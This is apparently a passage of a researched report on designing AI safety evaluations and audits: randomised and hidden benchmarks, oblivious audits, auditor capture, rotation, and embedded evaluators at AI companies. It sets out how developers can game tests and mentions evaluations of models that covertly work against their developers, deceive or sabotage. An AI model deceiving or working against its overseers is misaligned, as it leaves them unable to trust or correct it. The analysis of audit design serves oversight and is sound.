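where B is the most that the score on any one task can differ between two models, and TV measures how far the developer's expectations are from what matters to society. To calculate TV, take the difference for each task, ignore the signs, add them up and halve the total. Suppose privacy, urgent calls and tool failures deserve weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, but Marrowby expects 50%, 50% and zero. TV is then half of 10 + 10 + 20 percentage points, or 0.2, and the limit is 0.8B. That is a weak guarantee, and Marrowby still has no reason to work on tool failures. If its expectations matched the proper weights, the loss would be zero.

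Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with 400 tasks, using the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The tasks drew on eight skills, but the evaluator knew only 90 tasks, which used four of those skills. When the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks, a random draw led it close to the best result for society. A published list left it well short of that result, however many of the evaluator's tasks it included. No real developer took part, so the simulation can't show whether companies would change what they train on.

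### Steadier scores reveal more

A score based on one task is mostly luck. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a pool of N, and scores on single tasks have variance σ², the variance of the average score is

(σ² / k) × (N − k) / (N − 1)

Larger draws make the score steadier, but they also show the developer more of the pool. After t rounds it has seen m = k × t tasks, counting repeats. If the pool and the full set of tasks that matter both contain N tasks, the loss to society is at most

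4B × m / (m + N)

With 1,000 tasks and ten rounds, draws of 5 and 20 compare as follows:

| | Draws of 5 | Draws of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one round's score | 0.199σ² | 0.049σ² |
| Typical error if σ is 20 percentage points | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |
| Tasks seen after ten rounds | 50 | 200 |
| Upper limit on the loss after ten rounds | 0.19B | 0.67B |
| Rounds until the limit becomes useless | 67 | 17 |

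The larger draw halves the typical error but makes the limit on the loss three and a half times as high. No loss can exceed B, so the limit is useless once it reaches B, which happens when the number of tasks the developer has seen reaches a third of the total. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit. But the formula assumes that the developer's expectations match society's priorities at the start, and a developer with worse expectations could do harm from the first round.

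Truong and colleagues suggest choosing the draw size that minimises the sum of the variance and the loss. With 1,000 tasks, a σ of 0.2 and an evaluator that corrects a tenth of its test each round, their formula gives a draw of about two tasks. Few regulators would accept a score based on two tasks. The number is so low partly because the formula arbitrarily gives a unit of variance the same weight as a unit of lost performance.

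### Why the pool has to grow

The damage in this model comes from the developer learning what the evaluator leaves out. If Marrowby has seen 200 tasks and none involved a failing tool, it can be fairly confident that the pool contains no such tasks, and reshuffling the pool won't add any. If the pool matched what matters to society and Marrowby couldn't memorise individual questions, it would have no better strategy than making the agent safer in general, even after studying every draw.

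The evaluator therefore has to look for gaps in the test and fill them. In the model, the evaluator finds one gap each round, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight towards that gap and similar tasks. Each round multiplies the original bias by (1 − ρ). After ten rounds, about 35% of it remains if ρ is 0.1, and about 11% if ρ is 0.2. Some error always remains because each correction adds a small bias of its own.

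Truong and colleagues suggest finding gaps in a test through users' complaints, incident reports and reviews of its coverage. Marrowby's list of 200 unsafe events would be a good place to start, but if staff dealt with the tool failures in a spreadsheet and never logged them, a test based on the list will miss them too.

Writing or adopting new tasks is also slow. HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers published hundreds each year.

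### Secret audit dates

Evaluators can also randomise when they check. In their simulation of repeated audits, Burnat and Davidson tested what happens when an auditor picks four of the 12 periods at random and either announces the dates or keeps them secret:

| What the company does | Periods that pass before the auditor objects | Misstatement in unaudited periods |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the dates and adds five points only between audits | never | 400 |
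| Doesn't know the dates and adds five points every time | 1.3 | 400 |
| Guesses four dates and reports accurately only in those periods | 2.1 | 257 |

Keeping the dates secret makes detection much more likely. A company that guesses escapes only if it picks exactly the right four periods, a 1 in 495 chance. In all 30 runs, the auditor caught both companies that didn't know the dates.

But catching the company that exaggerates every time did not reduce its misstatement, which stayed at 400 because the simulation has no penalties. The guessing company's total is lower only because the company chose to report accurately in four periods.

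A real auditor would need to penalise exaggeration. Going roughly by the speeding example, the penalty would have to be more than three times what the company gains from exaggerating in one period to deter it, because each period has a one in three chance of an audit.

### Hiding which answers count

A company that can see what an auditor is checking may fix only that. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the adverts they turned up. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam adverts than other users did. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and proposes a way to prevent something similar in audits of automated decisions.

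The main example is a fairness audit, which compares how often a system gives a favourable decision to two groups of people. An ordinary audit is easy to cheat. If the auditor sends 400 cases, half from each group, the company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

In the new method, the company and the auditor first agree on a much larger set of cases. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which lets the auditor check that they don't change later. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a technique for fetching entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. A lookup in a one-gigabyte database takes about a tenth of a second.

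A dishonest company now has to falsify answers throughout the large set. To catch it, the auditor includes some check questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company falsifies m of n answers, and each of k check questions has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the company is

1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

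Godinot and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. To hide half of a 16-point racial gap, the company had to falsify 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit, but 156 of 2,778 when it didn't know which half the auditor would read. With 50 check questions and q at 0.8, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%, but with five it rose only from 11% to 21%.

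Across the data sets, the company generally had to falsify about four times as many answers, and the chance of detection roughly doubled. That doesn't help much when the chance is tiny to begin with, and for a set of social media posts with a very small gap to hide, it was still under 3% with 50 check questions. The company also knows the large set, so it could answer everything in it carefully and behave differently elsewhere. The check questions help with this too, provided that the auditor obtained the answers as an ordinary customer.

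The auditor must keep the check questions private. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who judges a company's honesty by comparing its answers with a reference collection of correct ones. They prove that if the company knows the collection, it can always pick answers that look both fair and honest. Some set of answers must look both, since otherwise the auditor would know the company was unfair without an audit, and a company that knows how both are judged can find that set. If Marrowby's auditor used a public collection of emergency calls with approved responses, Marrowby could look up the responses.

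### A benchmark with hidden prompts

AILuminate, from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, is a working example of a hidden safety test. It gives chatbots prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and bad medical advice, and grades the chatbots from Poor to Excellent. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (*AILuminate*, 2025) divided 24,000 prompts equally between a practice test and a hidden official test, and published only a tenth of the practice prompts.

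MLCommons runs the official test itself and designed the practice and official prompt sets to be statistically equivalent. Developers can practise, but if a model did much better on the practice test than on the official one, that would suggest it had memorised answers. MLCommons (2026) also describes checking individual prompts for staleness and keeping others in reserve to replace them.

But a developer that has the practice test knows what types of prompt the official test will contain. In version 1.0 of AILuminate, every prompt is a single message that gets a single reply. A developer could train heavily on single messages and earn a grade of Excellent without cheating, yet still have a chatbot that fails in longer conversations. In terms of Truong and colleagues' model, AILuminate hides the questions but publishes the list of tasks.

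*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, which rates 26 benchmarks on how well their makers have guarded against 57 possible failures. For example, BenchRisk assigns a severity of 0.8 to the problem of developers being able to run a test as often as they like. A maker that restricts access cuts the likelihood of this problem by 70%, which earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points.

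The rating's longevity score measures how well a benchmark stays useful as developers train for it. On a scale of 0 to 100, AILuminate scores 75 and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, scores 52. The other 24 score 28 or less, and the public version of ARC-AGI scores 9. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the low scorers would last much longer if they kept more of their material confidential. This includes the automatic grader, because a developer who had it could filter out every answer it would mark as harmful.

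These scores are expert judgements of precautions, mostly based on public documents, so they don't show whether the precautions worked. McGregor and several other BenchRisk authors also worked on AILuminate. The closest thing to a test of the ratings compares how quickly results improved on seven benchmarks. Models improved more slowly on the private ARC-AGI puzzles than on the other six, but, as McGregor and colleagues say, seven benchmarks are far too few to draw a conclusion.

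### Randomising a perturbation test

An evaluator could randomise Marrowby's perturbation test without writing many new requests. Suppose there are eight types of change (typos, an angry tone, a false claim of authority, a switch of language and so on), each with three strengths, and the evaluator applies either one type or two. Each request then has 24 versions with one change and 252 with two, or 276 in total. That makes 138,000 versions of the 500 requests, and the evaluator draws one version of each request at random.

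It is better to draw the number of changes first, then their types, then their strengths, so that the evaluator can decide how often each should appear. If the evaluator picked evenly from the 276 versions, 91% of the test would be double changes. One version per request is enough to estimate the average failure rate, but the evaluator would have to draw several versions of each request to count it as failed whenever any wording fails.

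Next, somebody has to check that each new version still means the same thing. Enough typos can turn "I smell gas" into "I smell grass", and an agent that doesn't call an engineer in response has done nothing wrong. Two people could compare each version with the original and replace it if it calls for a different response. They should do this before the agent answers, because afterwards they might be tempted to excuse failures by saying that the meaning had changed.

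The evaluator should also log the seed, the number that starts a computer's random draw. The same seed and software always produce the same draw, so another evaluator can rebuild the test later. Marrowby must not see the seed in advance, because it could then rebuild the test too. The evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed before the test and the seed itself afterwards, which proves that nobody swapped the seed after seeing the results, for example by running 20 draws and reporting only the best.

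Results from different draws are hard to compare. If an agent fails 5% of 500 requests in the March draw and 4% of 500 in the June draw, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so the agent may not have improved. Running both the March and June versions of the agent on the June draw would give a fairer comparison.

Marrowby's engineers could still train the agent on all eight types of change, so the evaluator should keep a few types unannounced and add new ones as complaints come in. The requests still need to come from ordinary-looking accounts, because randomising them doesn't stop the agent from recognising a test.

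### What secrecy costs

A company that fails a hidden test can't easily check whether the test was fair. OpenAI found serious flaws in most of the SWE-bench problems it audited, which it could do because it had access to the problems and their tests. If a hidden safety test had similar flaws, it might fail safe systems for years before anyone noticed. To address this, the evaluator could show Marrowby every request its agent failed, let it appeal, and then retire those requests. If the agent fails 25 requests in each of four tests a year, the evaluator has to replace up to 100 a year, which is a reasonable amount of work for catching its own mistakes.

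Hidden tests are also harder to reproduce. McGregor and colleagues attribute most of the low longevity scores to academic researchers, whose conferences encourage them to publish data so that others can repeat their work. That is a good reason to publish, and Truong and colleagues also accept that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. A second evaluator bound by confidentiality can repeat Marrowby's test if given the seed and the pool of requests, but the public still has to trust both evaluators.

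Finally, hidden tests leak. When an evaluator sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them, so the prompts may be secret only the first time. Google DeepMind (2026) is working with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons and others to test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in a "privacy-preserving environment", which could reduce this problem. Individuals and the firms that supply prompts can also leak them.

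An evaluator can look for leaks by giving old and fresh hidden requests to both the June version and the March version, which Marrowby built before the old requests were first used. If only the June version does much better on the old requests than on the fresh ones, the old requests have probably leaked.

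## Do rotated and independent evaluators give more honest results?

A hidden test works only if the person running it is willing to report a failure. Each year, Marrowby picks and pays the outside auditor who reads its log. If this year's auditor refuses to issue a certificate, Marrowby can hire somebody else next year. The law could make Marrowby change auditors every few years, or a regulator could choose the auditor. AI companies have recently begun to try letting evaluators work inside the company instead.

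### How an auditor becomes lenient

Suppose the audit earns the auditor a profit of £20,000 a year, and Marrowby will keep the same auditor for ten years if the reports are good. An auditor who refuses the certificate in the first year risks losing nine more years of profit, or £180,000. Even without a bribe, that risk could lead the auditor to accept an explanation for a gap in the log when they should have asked another question.

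Marrowby could also shop around by asking three auditors, before hiring one, how they would treat staff who use an unapproved chatbot. Even if all three answer honestly, Marrowby will end up with the most lenient. This is the same effect as releasing whichever of 20 equally safe versions tested best by luck.

Evaluators find it harder to be strict with a company they have known for a long time or depend on for access. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the developer to give it access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out that AI companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

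### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends the readings to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Both factories and auditors told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Factories under the usual system paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors presumably skipped measurements because their fees were too low to cover a proper audit.

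The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
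- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The colleges never audited this class of factory, so they would not lose clients by being strict. The checks were also hard to avoid. If an auditor invented readings at ten factories, and each had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance that none would be revisited would be about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

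Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some factories under the old rules and found that 29% of auditors' reports there falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, like the ambulance response times that bunched just under eight minutes. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. On average, auditors under the old rules understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations, and the new rules removed between half and 70% of that gap.

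The new rules also lowered average pollution at the factories they covered by 0.21 standard deviations, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from random assignment, because the four changes were made together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If a factory can't choose its auditor but nobody repeats the readings, it can pay the auditor privately for a good report. If somebody repeats the readings but factories still hire their own auditors, auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient. They also have some evidence, though not from the random comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy helped by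 itself.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the problem was not just a few bad auditors.

It is less clear how well this would carry over to AI. A second evaluator could repeat Marrowby's 500 requests even more easily than an engineer can repeat a pollution reading. But an auditor may also have to judge whether Marrowby's managers take gas calls seriously, which can't be settled by repeating a measurement.

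### Changing auditors every few years

Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, and people have argued for decades about whether rotation would fix it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. After Enron, three former chairmen of the SEC told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms regularly. Congress instead passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which let companies keep the same firm but required the partner in charge of the audit to change every five years. The European Union now requires listed companies to change firms, usually after ten years.

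Marrowby's figures illustrate the case for rotation. If the auditor had to leave after three years, a strict report in the first year would put £40,000 of later profit at risk instead of £180,000. A strict report in the third year would put none at risk. An auditor who expects a successor to read the same log next year also has a reason not to sign off on an obvious gap.

On the other hand, the auditor will want other clients after leaving Marrowby, and those clients may prefer somebody lenient. Rotation doesn't remove that incentive as long as companies choose their own auditors. Gujarat's old rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. They also made audit teams renew their certification every two years and limited each team to 15 factories a year. The reports were still often false. The three-year limit clearly wasn't enough, though it may have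 helped. Its effect couldn't be measured because every factory was subject to it, which left no others for comparison.

The main argument against rotation is that a new auditor doesn't know the client. Marrowby's auditor might take two years to discover that staff use a spreadsheet when the ticketing tool fails. The next auditor would start again from the official description of the system, and Marrowby would have no reason to mention the spreadsheet.

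The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much time a newcomer can need. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Had they left after two days, they would have worked from the incomplete set.

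### Who tests the most capable models

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, and a few private organisations, mostly nonprofits, do much of the rest. In 2026, METR carried out a risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage before its release, and assessed Meta's Muse Spark.

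These organisations are funded differently. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Evaluators mostly depend on developers for access, whoever funds them. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has, and that the contracts of those with more access were rarely public.

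In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers often share one connection with a usage cap, and they reach the cap before they can finish a thorough test. Chan thinks these problems arise because companies can withhold access.

That power can influence a report even if no money changes hands. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They told Reuters that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also acknowledged that their judgement calls in drafting and redacting were affected by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Readers could not have known this without their candor. Their worry is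 reasonable, since a harsh report that ends all future access might make everyone less safe.

### Levels of assurance

Readers need to know how much an evaluator had to take on trust from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe this. At the first level, which matches current best practice, the auditor relies a good deal on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and examines risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for developers of frontier models and want the leading developers to reach the second soon.

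The third and fourth levels do not exist yet, because nobody has the methods or the organisation for them. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result. At Marrowby, the auditor would have to be sure that no second log or private chat existed.

They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on its models' sabotage risk among the first audits to reach level one. So when a model is said to have had an "independent audit" today, readers should usually assume that the auditor believed much of what the company provided.

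The proposal also has rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A supervisory body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

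Most of these rules address a known weakness, but several people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business if it were adopted. The proposal also favors private auditors under public supervision over government auditors, arguing that governments struggle to keep expert staff and that no single institution should control all oversight. Both reasons are plausible, although the first would be weaker if governments paid more.

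### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such an embedded evaluator would observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees directly.

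Six days later Anthropic named its first evaluator, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) commits the company to giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. Accenture's staff are to test models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. It acknowledged that nobody had settled what evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should fund them in the long run.

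Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it told AFP that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which would be closer to Gujarat's central fund. Accenture has a second reason to please Anthropic, a business partnership announced in December 2025 in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). On the day Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition, but this conflict of interest is not evidence that its evaluators have been lenient.

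The right to publish is another source of conflict. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

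Anthropic's rule would work badly with rotation. If an evaluator gains the right to publish freely only after building a relationship, each replacement starts with less independence than the one it replaced.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
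| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, to begin with |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

This is more access than outsiders have usually had, but well short of an employee's, as Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale research group points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive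 conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI approve team members or set different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* is more positive about the choice of evaluators, but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is a serious omission, because checking this was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

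Some of the terms protect the evaluators' independence. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides the workspace. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but Transluce can tell the public if the redactions affected its conclusions, and it will list the access requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI's board-level safety committee gets the full version. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Readers can therefore learn that information is missing, but not what it is.

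Employees must also feel able to speak to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who have followed the news may well decide not to talk to evaluators.

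### When the law requires an audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party safety auditors for AI, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's governor approved SB 1119, a law on children's safety with companion chatbots, on 10 September 2026. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list SB 1119 among recent laws that require audits or similar assessments. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would introduce national audit requirements for frontier AI companies.

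A legal requirement ensures that an audit takes place, but its honesty depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what happens to an auditor who signs a false report. Gujarat's audits were compulsory for 13 years before the experiment, and a factory that failed to submit one risked losing its water and electricity. Under New York City's hiring law, some employers paid for a bias audit and then didn't publish it. If a law lets the developer hire the auditor and renew the contract, honesty depends entirely on rules against conflicts of interest, and rotation adds little unless someone else chooses the next auditor.

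### Rotation, embedding and random assignment

The three designs find out different things, and a company would have to influence each in a different way:

| Design | What the evaluator is well placed to learn | How a company could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated | What the previous evaluator overlooked | Choose a lenient successor, or let a newcomer run out of time |
| Embedded | How models and decisions change over months, and what employees worry about | Narrow the access, or offer evaluators jobs |
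| Randomly assigned | Whether the company's claims survive a check by somebody it didn't choose | Influence who is in the pool, or pay the evaluator privately |

The best audit design depends partly on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to do three auditing jobs, and varied the networks' size, number of queries and access to a model's internal workings. More queries and larger auditing networks mattered more than internal access for estimating whether a system treats two groups differently. A randomly assigned outside evaluator could do that job well with enough queries.

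Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another. Some access was also crucial for detecting lies by language models, but more of it added little. Extra access did not always help when the auditing network had not been trained on that kind of lie. The first two experiments used very small models, and the third covered four language models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's largest systems. They do suggest that an evaluator without access to the internals could sometimes ask for more queries and computing power instead.

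An outsider can't learn from querying a model that managers overruled a worried engineer, but an embedded evaluator might hear about it over lunch. After two years of daily lunches with the engineers, though, that evaluator will probably also find it harder to write that their work is unsafe. A company can also influence evaluators more directly, by offering to buy their firm. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

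Random assignment is the best way to stop companies shopping for lenient evaluators, because a reputation for leniency no longer wins work. But it depends on whoever keeps the list and runs the draw. In Gujarat the researchers did this themselves, and a regulator that wanted to attract AI companies might be less careful. Companies also need some way to object to an evaluator who works for a competitor, but if five evaluators qualify and a company can reject three of them as security risks, it can narrow the draw to the two it prefers.

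Marrowby could combine the designs, as the Gujarat rules did with their repeat visits. One auditor could spend months with the customer-service team. A second, drawn at random and paid from a central fund, could repeat a fifth of the first auditor's checks without warning.

### Too few evaluators

Rotation and random assignment require a pool of people who can do the work, and that pool is currently small. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having the money. AI companies want the same people. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies with the revolving door between regulators and industry. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary, and inside access to the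 most advanced models may attract people even more than the pay.

Independent assessments would not need an enormous staff. Apollo's assessment takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. Two such assessments a year for each of five developers would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time. But those 20 people would assess only whether models work against their developers. Each new team also needs time to learn. If that takes two weeks, it uses a third of a six-week assessment but only about an eighth of a four-month one, so frequent rotation takes up a larger share of the work when assessments are short.

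Cooling-off periods would make the shortage worse at first. A researcher who can't join an AI company for a year after leaving an evaluator may decide not to work for the evaluator at all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia when no single one has all the skills, which would help spread scarce expertise. Evaluators can also give some of the work to AI. The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on AI because they had so much material to review. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

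### Secrets and security

Rotating evaluators increases the risk of a leak, however small the risk from each person, because more people get deep access and any of them could leak a company's secrets or have a password stolen. Suppose each evaluator has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious leak. The chance of at least one leak is about 3% with one team of six, and about 11% if four teams of six take turns. The company can cancel each team's passwords when the team leaves, but it can't make anyone forget how a model was trained. The 0.5% is invented, and the real figure may be far lower with careful screening.

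According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second measure would make leaks to a rival less likely, but it would also prevent anyone from comparing two companies' practices at the same time and leave fewer evaluators available for each.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and devices, as Transluce will at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing especially sensitive material to only part of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. Each of these precautions also gives the company some influence over the evaluation. A company that supplies the laptop may be able to see what the evaluator searches for, and employees will speak less freely if a colleague is taking notes.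 Evaluators could accept the company's laptop for reading source code and still insist on interviewing staff alone.
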